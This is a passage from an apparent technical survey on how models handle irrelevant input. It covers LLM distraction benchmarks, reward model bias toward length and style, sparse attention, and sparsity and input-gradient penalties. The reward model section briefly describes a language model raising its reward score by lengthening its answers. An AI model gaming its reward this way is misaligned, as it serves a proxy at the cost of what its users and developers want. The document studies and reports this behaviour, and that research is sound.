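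### Early tests with school mathematics

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence, for example about a neighbour's shoe size, to each of 100 school mathematics problems. They varied the sentence to produce 58,052 problems and used 4,000 of them. OpenAI's Codex, prompted to work step by step, solved 95 per cent of the original problems and 72.4 per cent of the altered ones. It solved every tested variation of only 6 per cent of the original problems.

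The test used only problems that at least one of its prompting methods already solved, so some drop in accuracy would be expected from any change of wording. That selection doesn't explain why accuracy was 80.7 per cent when the irrelevant sentence was off-topic but 63.1 per cent when it was on the problem's own topic.

Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent. From the same baseline, including a distractor in the worked example raised accuracy to 76.8 per cent, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1 per cent.

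In its GSM-NoOp test, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) gave models maths problems containing a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Two models subtracted the five and answered 185 instead of 190. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by over 65 per cent for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause generally didn't restore accuracy.

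The paper suggests that the models' training problems contained only necessary information. If so, using every number in a problem was a shortcut that worked throughout training.

### Reasoning models and current results

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained to reason at length can also be distracted. They used a weaker model to search for distracting sentences, then added three of them, one at a time, to 225 mathematics problems. DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, counting a problem as wrong if the model erred with any of the three sentences.

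This threefold increase is weak evidence that the sentences had an effect, because three independent attempts, each with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, would produce at least one error 4.4 per cent of the time without them. When the sentences were tested separately, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives left R1's error rate unchanged. A question suggesting a wrong answer doubled the error rate, but that question is closer to a misleading hint than to irrelevant text.

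Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight more recent models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and sampled 20 answers with this text and 20 without it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the probability of answering question $i$ correctly, they define instability as

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|\Delta_i|,$$

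so gains and losses on different questions don't cancel. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in percentage points. The last two columns exclude an estimate of the variation due to sampling.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Average drop in the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
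| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Average accuracy barely changed for most models, but some individual answers changed a lot. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models' changes. This pattern resembles the attacks in an earlier section that fooled only one network.

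Step-by-step reasoning reduced sensitivity to irrelevant text, lowering GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Training a model to follow instructions and match human preferences tended to increase that sensitivity. On an older version of the benchmark, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way was 20 points more accurate than the base model, but its average drop in the worst tenth of questions was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base model.

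Plausible distractors do more damage. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 60 graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and 13.9 points for models with no reasoning mode, a difference that could be due to chance.

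Reasoning may help less here because the passage misdirects the reasoning. But Akimitsu compared different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off. The problems are available only on request, so most readers can't check that every passage is irrelevant. An AI judge graded most answers, but this is unlikely to explain the drop, which was larger, at 21 points, on answers graded by a fixed rule.

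Results on logic puzzles are more mixed. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested remained stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and some made no errors with 128. But a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65 per cent accuracy with 64. *QMFOL* (2026) found smaller declines for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 than for most other models. After a follow-up test on the least robust model, the paper attributed that model's losses mainly to the distracting rules, not to the longer prompt.

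Text that is plainly unrelated to the question now reduces average accuracy less than it used to. An off-topic sentence lowered Codex's accuracy by about 14 points in 2023, while 10,000 tokens of made-up words did not lower GPT-5.5's by more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. Text that looks relevant still has a large effect. A sentence on the problem's topic lowered Codex's accuracy by 32 points and Akimitsu's passages lowered accuracy by 12, but the tasks are too different to tell how much of that difference is progress. Stronger models have also come out since these studies.

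### Reward models that respond to length and style

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a network that scores answers and is meant to reflect human preferences. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula for the probability that answer $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

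$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. The paper examines five style cues that can affect these scores: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold type.

Preference training can create this sensitivity even with unlimited data. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on these choices minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher. Length is a shortcut if people chose those answers for some other reason, or if the developer doesn't want length to count. A language model trained to maximise the score can then raise it by lengthening all its answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this second stage of training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the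 original data.

RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many models score close to chance on these pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, another reward-model benchmark, for features that separate preferred from rejected answers. In one of the benchmark's six sections, nine of the ten strongest features concerned form, chiefly the length and formatting of the rejected answers. A reward model could therefore score well on that section partly by responding to style.

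Removing all sensitivity to length can also do harm, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and score. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses mathematics answers, which can be made longer without becoming wrong. It aims to ensure that extra words alone never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features related to quality from others inside the reward model, and reports much less sensitivity to length and flattery.

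### Changing attention

Some replacements for softmax can give a token a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of these called entmax. One member, sparsemax, uses

$$\alpha_i=\max(0,\,z_i-\tau),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. In the worked example, any gap of at least 1 gives the relevant token all the weight, regardless of the length of the context. The drawback is that a token with zero weight sends no gradient back to its score, so a head that wrongly excludes a token gets no direct signal to include it.

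Another approach keeps only the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that dilution can return in versions that average softmax weights across several heads before choosing which tokens to keep. Differential attention computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts a multiple of one from the other. The subtraction partly cancels the weight that both sets place on irrelevant tokens, but rarely reduces it to exactly zero.

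*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes the retrieval failures that occur with larger numbers of documents to dilution. One of the remedies it tests adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no good match can produce a small output instead of spreading its full weight over irrelevant tokens.

All of these methods depend on the scores. They can remove filler that scores low, but a plausible distractor may score as high as the relevant text.

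### Training with distractors and removing them

Distractor training gives a model examples in which it has to ignore part of the text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested the language model of that name on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents that didn't contain the answer. The documents lowered scores by 30 to 40 per cent, even though earlier training on long texts had improved the model's results on standard long-context benchmarks. After training on questions with irrelevant context, the drop was 10 per cent.

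In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used artificial mathematics problems with controlled distractors to test whether a model learns to ignore only the kind of distractor it trained on. Training with strong distractors improved results both on problems like those in training and on problems outside the training range.

Paired examples make the training signal more specific by giving the model the same question with and without the irrelevant text and penalising any difference between its two predictions. Kukreja and colleagues copied the internal activations at the last position from the run without the distractor into the run with it, which recovered 97.6 per cent of the lost accuracy on average. This suggests how much paired training could achieve, but doesn't show that it could achieve the same recovery. Copying activations requires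 a clean copy of every prompt, whereas paired training would need one only during training.

A distracting sentence can be blocked when the model answers, without retraining the model. *EXCISE* (2026) does this for medical questions by finding the sentence whose removal most weakens the model's current answer. When a second irrelevant sentence was present, this method blocked the original distractor in 54 to 80 per cent of the questions that the model had answered correctly without the distractor but incorrectly with it. A simpler version, which blocked the sentence that fitted the case least well, blocked the distractor in only 24 to 31 per cent of these questions, because it usually chose the harmless second sentence.

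## Sparsity penalties on inputs and weights

In the running example, standard training leaves a weight near 0.01 on each of 1,000 noise inputs and leaves the weight on each of 100 constant inputs at its random starting value. A sparsity penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the network uses more weights or more inputs, so training sets most of the unwanted weights to exactly zero.

### Why an L1 penalty produces exact zeros

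As a function of one weight $w$, the training loss in the running example is $w^2-2cw$ plus a constant. For a noise input, $c$ is its chance correlation with the label noise. An L1 penalty adds $2\tau|w|$, and the minimum moves to

$$w=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c|-\tau,\,0).$$

This is the soft-threshold formula. For positive $w$ the slope of the penalised loss is $2(w-c+\tau)$, and for negative $w$ it is $2(w-c-\tau)$. If $|c|$ is below $\tau$, the loss rises in both directions away from zero, so the best weight is exactly zero. An L2 penalty $\lambda w^2$ instead gives $w=c/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $c$ is, because the penalty's slope shrinks to zero along with the weight. The L1 penalty's slope stays the same size however small the weight gets.

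The chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the largest of 1,000 such numbers rarely exceeds $0.01\sqrt{2\ln1000}\approx0.037$. With $\tau=0.037$, an average of 0.2 noise inputs keep a nonzero weight. The weight on $x_1$ falls from 1 to about 0.963, which adds 0.0014 to the expected squared error, compared with an excess of 0.11 after standard training. The L1 penalty can separate $x_1$ from the noise inputs because the L1 norm depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the vector $(1,0)$ by 45 degrees raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.41, so the penalty breaks the rotation symmetry that limits standard training.

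Whether weights reach exactly zero also depends on the minimisation method. Plain gradient descent on $2\tau|w|$ overshoots zero, so the weights alternate between positive and negative values. With a step size of 0.1, the 1,000 noise weights would keep absolute values of about 0.004 each, which sum to roughly 4. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) notes that networks trained this way need a separate thresholding step afterwards. A proximal method avoids this by taking an ordinary gradient step on the prediction loss and then applying the soft-threshold formula, with the threshold scaled by the step size. In the running example, it also sets the weights on all 100 constant inputs to zero within about a dozen steps, because the prediction loss does not oppose the penalty on them.

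### Penalising an input's weights as a group

Each input to a network feeds many hidden units, and the network is guaranteed to ignore an input only if all the weights leaving it are zero. Suppose an L1 penalty removes 95 per cent of the first-layer weights at random. With 100 hidden units, the chance that an input loses all its connections is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent.

The group lasso adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_j\|w_j\|_2$, where $w_j$ contains all the weights leaving input $j$ and the L2 norm is not squared. *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks* (2019) points out that squaring the norm would give a weighted L2 penalty, which shrinks groups of weights without removing them.

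Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, combine the group penalty with an L1 penalty on single weights. They minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_i L^{(i)}+\lambda_0\sum_{a\ge2}\|W_a\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_j\big[(1-\alpha)\|w_j\|_1+\alpha\|w_j\|_2\big],$$

where $W_a$ holds the weights of layer $a$. Each training step has three parts:

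1. Take a gradient step of size $\gamma$ on the first two terms.
2. Soft-threshold every first-layer weight by $\gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$.
3. Multiply each input's weights by $\max\big(0,\,1-\gamma\lambda\alpha/\|w_j\|_2\big)$, which sets the whole group to zero if its norm is small enough.

They tune $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and the size of the network, and fix $\lambda_0$ at a small value because it has little effect. They prove that the excess prediction error shrinks at a rate of $s^{5/2}\log d/N$, where $s$ is the number of relevant inputs and $d$ the total. Increasing $d$ from a thousand to a million only doubles this quantity. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights, but their algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a point where the penalised loss stops improving locally.

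Shrinkage makes the penalty hard to tune. In the running example, expected test error is lowest at a threshold of about 0.0265, where about eight noise inputs keep nonzero weights. Raising the threshold to 0.037 would remove them but shrink the useful weight further, so someone who tunes for prediction will keep some irrelevant inputs. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) reports the same tendency for the group lasso in networks and proposes a concave penalty as a remedy, which rises steeply near zero and flattens for large weights. Another remedy is to use the penalty only to select inputs and then retrain without it. Refitting the running example on $x_1$ alone reduces the excess error to 0.0001.

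### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, control each input through a single number. They add a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output, $f(x)=\theta\cdot x+g_W(x)$, where $g_W$ is an ordinary network, and solve

$$\min_{\theta,W}\ L(\theta,W)+\lambda\|\theta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad |W_{jk}|\le M|\theta_j|\ \text{ for every hidden unit }k.$$

If the penalty sets $\theta_j$ to zero, the constraint also forces every first-layer weight on input $j$ to zero. With $M=0$, only the linear part remains, and a very large $M$ barely restricts the network's use of inputs.

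Training starts with a network that uses all the inputs. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ by a small factor at a time, continuing from the previous weights, until no inputs are left. After each gradient step, it moves $\theta_j$ and input $j$'s first-layer weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraint, allowing for the penalty. This produces models with every level of sparsity and takes little more computation than training one model. Starting with few inputs and adding more gave higher test errors. The user chooses $\lambda$ on validation data and can usually leave $M$ at 10.

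Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random numbers to a table of Boston house prices with 13 real columns. LassoNet's test error was lowest with 13 columns selected, 12 of them real. They also used LassoNet to select 50 inputs from each of six larger datasets and trained a new network on those alone. Accuracy on MNIST was 87.3 per cent with 50 of the 784 pixels and 92.8 per cent with all of them. On activity data from smartphone sensors, it was 84.9 per cent with 50 of the 561 inputs and 85.3 per cent with all of them. LassoNet matched or beat three other selection methods on every dataset. Fifty is an arbitrary number of inputs, and the drop on MNIST suggests that some of the discarded pixels were useful.

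The direct connection is poorly suited to inputs that matter only in combination with others, like the two coin flips in the first section. The best linear weight on each flip is zero, but with $M=10$, a hidden weight of 1 requires $|\theta_j|\ge0.1$. This nonzero linear weight increases the penalty, and the rest of the network has to cancel its effect.

### Stochastic gates

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* penalises the number of inputs in use instead of the size of their weights. It multiplies each input by a gate

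$$z_j=\max\big(0,\min(1,\ \mu_j+\epsilon_j)\big),\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where training adjusts $\mu_j$ along with the network's weights. The gate is open, meaning above zero, with probability $\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The objective is the average loss under random gates plus the expected number of open ones:

$$\mathbb E_z\big[L(f(x\odot z),y)\big]+\lambda\sum_j\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma).$$

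Here $x\odot z$ is the input with each entry multiplied by its gate. Every $\mu_j$ starts at 0.5, and the noise is switched off after training. The user mainly tunes $\lambda$. The penalty for an open gate is about the same whether the weights applied to that input are large or small, so it doesn't shrink those weights.

The noise also means that closed gates can reopen. Without it, an input whose gate closes early in training no longer affects the output, so its gate receives no gradient and stays closed. In one simulation with 60 examples, the version with noise reopened a relevant input's gate after about 4,000 passes through the data.

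On a breast cancer dataset, the method kept 2 of 221 variables and ranked patients' survival times slightly better than a network using all 221, with a concordance index (the share of comparable pairs put in the right order) of 0.633 against 0.612. It also distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 92.4 per cent accuracy using about six pixels. *GRAFT* (2026) uses the same gates in a newer survival model. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Grisci, 2026) describes a simpler layer that gives each input one trainable weight, starting at $1/d$, and adds a modified L1 penalty.

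### Comparing the methods on real tables

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, compared selection methods on 12 datasets after adding columns of three kinds: random numbers, noisy copies of real columns, and products of two real columns. They trained a fully connected network on the columns each method selected. The table gives average ranks among nine methods (lower is better) when 75 per cent of the columns had been added.

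| Selection method | Random columns | Noisy copies | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Linear test of each column alone | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Group lasso on first layer | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Group lasso with adaptive weights | 4.3 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| LassoNet | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

Random columns are easy to remove, and a simple test of each column removed them better than the network penalties did. On a product-classification dataset, for instance, the group lasso raised accuracy from 74.9 to 79.9 per cent, and the test raised it to 80.6. The test fails on noisy copies because each copy predicts the label by itself. Every method was also given the correct number of columns to keep, which is rarely known in practice.

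All the network methods in the table depend on gradient descent finding a good solution to a problem with many local minima. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids gradient descent. For independent standard normal inputs, its method averages the matrices $y\,(xx^\top-I)$ over the examples and keeps the inputs with large entries in the leading eigenvectors. The paper proves that this method finds the relevant inputs given enough data. However, the input distribution must be known or estimated, and the method relies on curvature in the function. In the running example, this average is zero for every input, including $x_1$, so the method would miss a purely linear effect.

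### Writing each weight as a product

A model can also favour sparse solutions without any penalty. If each weight is a product $w_j=u_jv_j$ and gradient descent trains both factors, strong weights grow first. Researchers call this a spindly network because each input reaches the next layer through its own thin chain of two connections.

Let both factors start at the same small positive value. For very small steps, $u_j$ changes at a rate of $-v_j\,\partial L/\partial w_j$ and $v_j$ at a rate of $-u_j\,\partial L/\partial w_j$, so

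$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=-2w_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=4w_j(c_j-w_j),$$

where the last step uses the running example's loss. A small weight thus grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to $c_j$. This rate is 4 for $x_1$ and about 0.04 for a typical noise input with a positive chance correlation.

If every factor starts at 0.01, every weight starts at 0.0001. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on $x_1$ reaches 0.99 after about 345 steps. By then a typical noise weight has grown by only 15 per cent, and it takes about 11,500 steps to get halfway to its chance value of 0.01. Stopping at 345 steps gives an excess error of about 0.0002. Training to convergence would bring back much of the overfitting, because the loss hasn't changed. The constant inputs keep their starting weights, as in standard training, but those are now only 0.0001.

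Equal positive factors can't produce a negative weight. Warmuth and colleagues therefore also analysed, in 2024, a closely related update that allows both signs:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\sqrt{w^2+4\beta^2}\;\nabla L(w).$$

The square root makes the step size for each weight roughly proportional to the weight itself. With $d$ inputs, $\beta=1/(2d)$, $\eta=1/4$ and $4\sqrt d$ steps, they prove that the excess error is at most

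$$\frac{10\,\sigma^2\ln(2d/\delta)}{N}+9\,e^{-\frac83\sqrt d+2\ln d}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise. For 1,024 inputs, 102,400 examples, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.001. No rotation-invariant method can get below 0.0099 on the same problem. The bound requires about 85 examples per input, far more than the ten in the running example, but in their simulations the actual error was well below it. Without label noise, the advantage appears with fewer examples than inputs. In 2020 Warmuth and colleagues cited a bound of $\log d/k$ after $k$ examples for a spindly network, which is 0.014 for 1,000 inputs and 500 examples, where a rotation-invariant method has a loss of at least 0.5.

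For classification, Ghosh and colleagues give the time to stop as about

$$t=\frac{\log d}{2\,w_{\min}\,a},$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest relevant weight and $a$ is the average slope of the function that turns scores into probabilities. Halving the smallest relevant weight doubles the required training time, and the noise weights keep growing meanwhile. Nobody knows $w_{\min}$ in advance, so in practice one stops when the loss on validation data is lowest. The proof also needs a lot of data. For one relevant input with a weight of 1 among 1,000, its stated condition requires about 64,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence. In a simulation with only 1,000 examples and 50 inputs, five of them relevant, the product model still had the lower validation error.

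Adding weight decay to the factors removes the need for careful stopping. For any $u$ and $v$ with product $w$,

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)\ \ge\ \lambda|w|,$$

with equality when $|u|=|v|$. Decay pushes the factors towards equal size, and an ordinary L2 penalty on them then acts as an L1 penalty on the weight. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, extend this to groups by multiplying all the weights leaving an input by one shared factor. They prove that the resulting loss has the same local minima as the group lasso. Standard optimisers can minimise it directly, because it has no corner at zero. Using more than two factors gives a concave penalty, which shrinks large weights less.

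### Sparsity and robustness to attack

In a linear model, removing small weights limits how far an attacker can move the output. In the running example, with the L1 threshold of 0.037, changing every input by 0.1, including the constant ones, moves the output by about 0.1 instead of 1.2.

When the small weights are useful, removing them improves robustness but lowers accuracy. The model that Tsipras and colleagues describe has one strong input and many weak ones. If we fit it by least squares with the same L1 threshold, each weak input's correlation with the error left by the strong input is only about 0.007, so the penalty removes all the weak inputs. The attack then no longer changes the predictions, but accuracy without an attack is 95 per cent instead of 99.9.

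Sparsity among a network's inner weights does not reliably remove sensitivity to irrelevant inputs. Most pruning aims to make a network smaller, and for that purpose it matters little which connections are removed. If pruning removes 90 per cent of the first-layer weights at random and there are 100 hidden units, each input has a 99.997 per cent chance of keeping at least one connection, so the network still responds to practically every pixel. Pruning can even raise sensitivity by deleting one of two paths whose effects cancel.

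The evidence from deep networks is mixed. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang et al. (2018) found that moderately sparse networks resisted attacks better than dense ones, but that very sparse networks could be easier to attack. Bhusal et al. and Elimadi found that adversarial training can make attribution maps and features sparser, but this doesn't mean that imposing sparsity on an ordinary network would make it robust.

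### Where input selection fails

Selecting inputs works only if the same inputs are irrelevant in every example. The random corner patch in Kim and colleagues' experiment meets this condition, so a gate on each of its pixels could remove it. In BlockMNIST, the uninformative block may be at the top or the bottom, so every pixel position sometimes carries the digit and no gate can close. Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel has no fixed meaning unless the images are aligned, and they chose image datasets with centred objects. For other images, they suggest selecting convolutional filters instead of pixels. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) lets the gates depend on another variable, which helps if that variable is known and indicates which inputs matter.

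Correlated inputs make the selection unstable. If the running example contained two exact copies of $x_1$, the L1 penalty would be the same whether one copy had the whole weight of 0.963 or the two shared it in any positive split. Which copy was kept would depend on chance, so a scientist shouldn't conclude that the discarded one is irrelevant. Cherepanova and colleagues found that selection methods agreed least when the added columns were products of real ones, which share information with the real columns.

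The L1 penalty can also select an irrelevant input, even with unlimited data. Let $y=x_1+x_2+\varepsilon$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ independent, and let a third input be $x_3=0.6x_1+0.6x_2$ plus noise, scaled to unit variance. A small weight on $x_3$ replaces 1.2 times as much weight on the other two, so using it lowers the L1 norm. At a threshold of $\tau$, the best solution gives $x_3$ a weight of about $0.7\tau$, although it adds no information. This example violates the irrepresentable condition on the correlations, which Du and colleagues note the L1 penalty needs to guarantee a correct selection.

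Sparsity penalties also leave shortcuts in place, because shortcuts predict the label in the training data. In the extended running example, a threshold of 0.037 only lowers the weight on the scanner artefact from 0.5 to about 0.46. A preference for few inputs can even make a network rely more on a shortcut. When Warmuth and colleagues added ten inputs that encoded the class, the spindly network gave those inputs much larger weights and almost ignored the pictures, and the fully connected network did the same to a lesser extent. The added inputs were also correct in the test data, but if they had not been, the spindly network would have had little else to rely on.

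## Penalties on the input gradient

Unlike a sparsity penalty, a penalty on the size of the input gradient can treat the same input differently in each example. It can lower the response to a pixel in one picture and leave it unchanged in another. The simplest objective is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L\big(f(x^{(i)};\theta),y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x^{(i)};\theta)\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a network with several outputs, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian takes the place of the last term.

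Drucker and Le Cun introduced a penalty of this kind in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), and a journal paper followed in 1992. They called the method double backpropagation and intended it to improve accuracy on new data. It penalises the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output.

### One training step

The penalty depends on the weights through the input gradient $v=\nabla_x f(x;\theta)$, so training needs to know how $v$ changes with each weight:

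$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\|v\|_2^2=2\Big(\frac{\partial v}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}v=2\,\frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla_\theta f(x+r\,v;\theta)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

On the right, $v$ is a fixed direction, and the expression is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves along it. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, use this to compute the result exactly without building the full table of second derivatives. For one example and one output, a training step works as follows:

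1. A forward pass computes the output and the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient for every weight. Continued down to the inputs, it also gives $v$.
3. A second forward pass computes how fast each unit's activation would change if the input moved along $v$.
4. A second backward pass computes how fast each weight's gradient would change. Multiplied by $2\lambda$, this is the gradient of the penalty.
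5. The optimiser adds the two gradients and updates the weights.

The second pair of passes takes about as much computation as the first. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured slightly more than twice the usual time per batch. Mehrpanah and colleagues present their indirect approach, which works through training settings, as an alternative that needs less computation.

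### The link to training with noise

Adding random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect. Let $\xi$ be noise with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ on each input, drawn independently, and let $H$ be the table of second derivatives of $f$ with respect to the inputs. For small noise,

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+v\cdot\xi+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi.$$

Subtracting the label, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

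$$\mathbb E_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2\approx\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\eta^2\|v\|_2^2+\eta^2\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The middle term is the gradient penalty with $\lambda=\eta^2$. The last term can be negative, which would make it unsafe to minimise directly.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the last term is negligible at the minimum. When the term is averaged over the labels that can occur at $x$, it has a factor equal to the difference between $f(x)$ and the mean label. At the minimum this difference is of order $\eta^2$, so the whole term is of order $\eta^4$. The argument requires small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to come close to the best predictor.

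For two-class cross-entropy, Bishop's penalty works out as

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x s\|_2^2,$$

where $s$ is the score and $p$ the probability computed from it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so small noise penalises the same slope 25 times less when the network is confident.

Training with noise needs no second backward pass, but Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, point out that averaging the noise out takes many more samples. If an example has an error of 1, a gradient of length 1 and noise with $\eta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.01, but a single noisy copy moves the squared error up or down at random by about 0.2. Averaging over about 400 noisy copies of that example brings the random part down to the size of the penalty.

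### Ridge regression in the running example

In a linear model, the input gradient equals the weight vector at every input, so the objective becomes the average squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$. This is ridge regression, and its equivalence to adding input noise is exact. As in the previous section, the L2 penalty divides each weight by about $1+\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, which corresponds to adding noise as large as the inputs, the weight on $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.5 and a typical noise weight falls from 0.01 to 0.005. The relevant weight is still a hundred times larger than a typical irrelevant one. The expected squared error rises from 1.1 to about 1.28, because halving the relevant weight adds more error than halving the noise weights removes.

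The penalty removes the weights on the 100 constant inputs, as weight decay did in the second section. Krogh and Hertz proved more generally that, in linear networks, weight decay suppresses the components of the weight vector that the training examples don't determine.

A smaller gradient doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. If the sign of the output decides the class, halving every weight on the varying inputs leaves every ordinary prediction unchanged, and attacks on those inputs succeed exactly as often as before.

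### Other norms, other gradients and nonlinear networks

In a linear model, replacing the squared L2 norm with the L1 norm gives the L1 penalty of the previous section, which sets most of the noise weights to exactly zero. The L1 norm also suits defending against attacks that change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ estimates how much such an attack can raise the loss. Adversarial training with small attacks implicitly applies a similar penalty.

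The gradient of the loss behaves differently from the gradient of the output. For two classes and a score $s$,

$$\|\nabla_x L\|=(1-p)\,\|\nabla_x s\|,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident. Suppose the score is 2 and its slope is 1, so that the loss has a slope of 0.12. Multiplying the final weights by five gives a score of 10 and a slope of 5, but the slope of the loss falls to 0.0002. The decision boundary hasn't moved.

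In a nonlinear network, the slope can vary from input to input. The output can be nearly flat around the examples of each class and change in the gap between classes, so a useful input can keep its influence without a large penalty. Nonlinearity also helps in the problem from the section on attribution maps, where the label appears at one of five positions. Adding the five inputs gives a gradient of 1 at every position. A function that ignores small values, scaled to give the same outputs, has a gradient of 2 at the position that holds the label and zero elsewhere. The squared L2 norm of the gradient is 5 for the sum and 4 for the second function, while the L1 norm is 5 for the sum and 2 for the second function. Both penalties therefore favour the function without leakage, and the L1 penalty favours it more strongly.

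Weight decay and gradient penalties are also no longer equivalent in nonlinear networks because, as Flake and Pearlmutter note, large weights don't always produce large derivatives. In the first section's example, an input's effects through two hidden units cancel, so the gradient penalty on that input is zero, but weight decay would still shrink the units' large incoming weights.

### Early results on small images

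Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation on MNIST, on greyscale versions of the SVHN house numbers and on notMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. They attacked each network with images made to fool it and with images made to fool networks trained in other ways. The penalised networks kept much of their accuracy on images made to fool other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against attacks no stronger than those used in training, but the penalty generally did better against stronger ones.

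However, the penalised networks looked vulnerable to attacks computed from their own gradients, and those attacks fooled every other network in the comparison about equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave networks the best protection against attacks computed from their own gradients.

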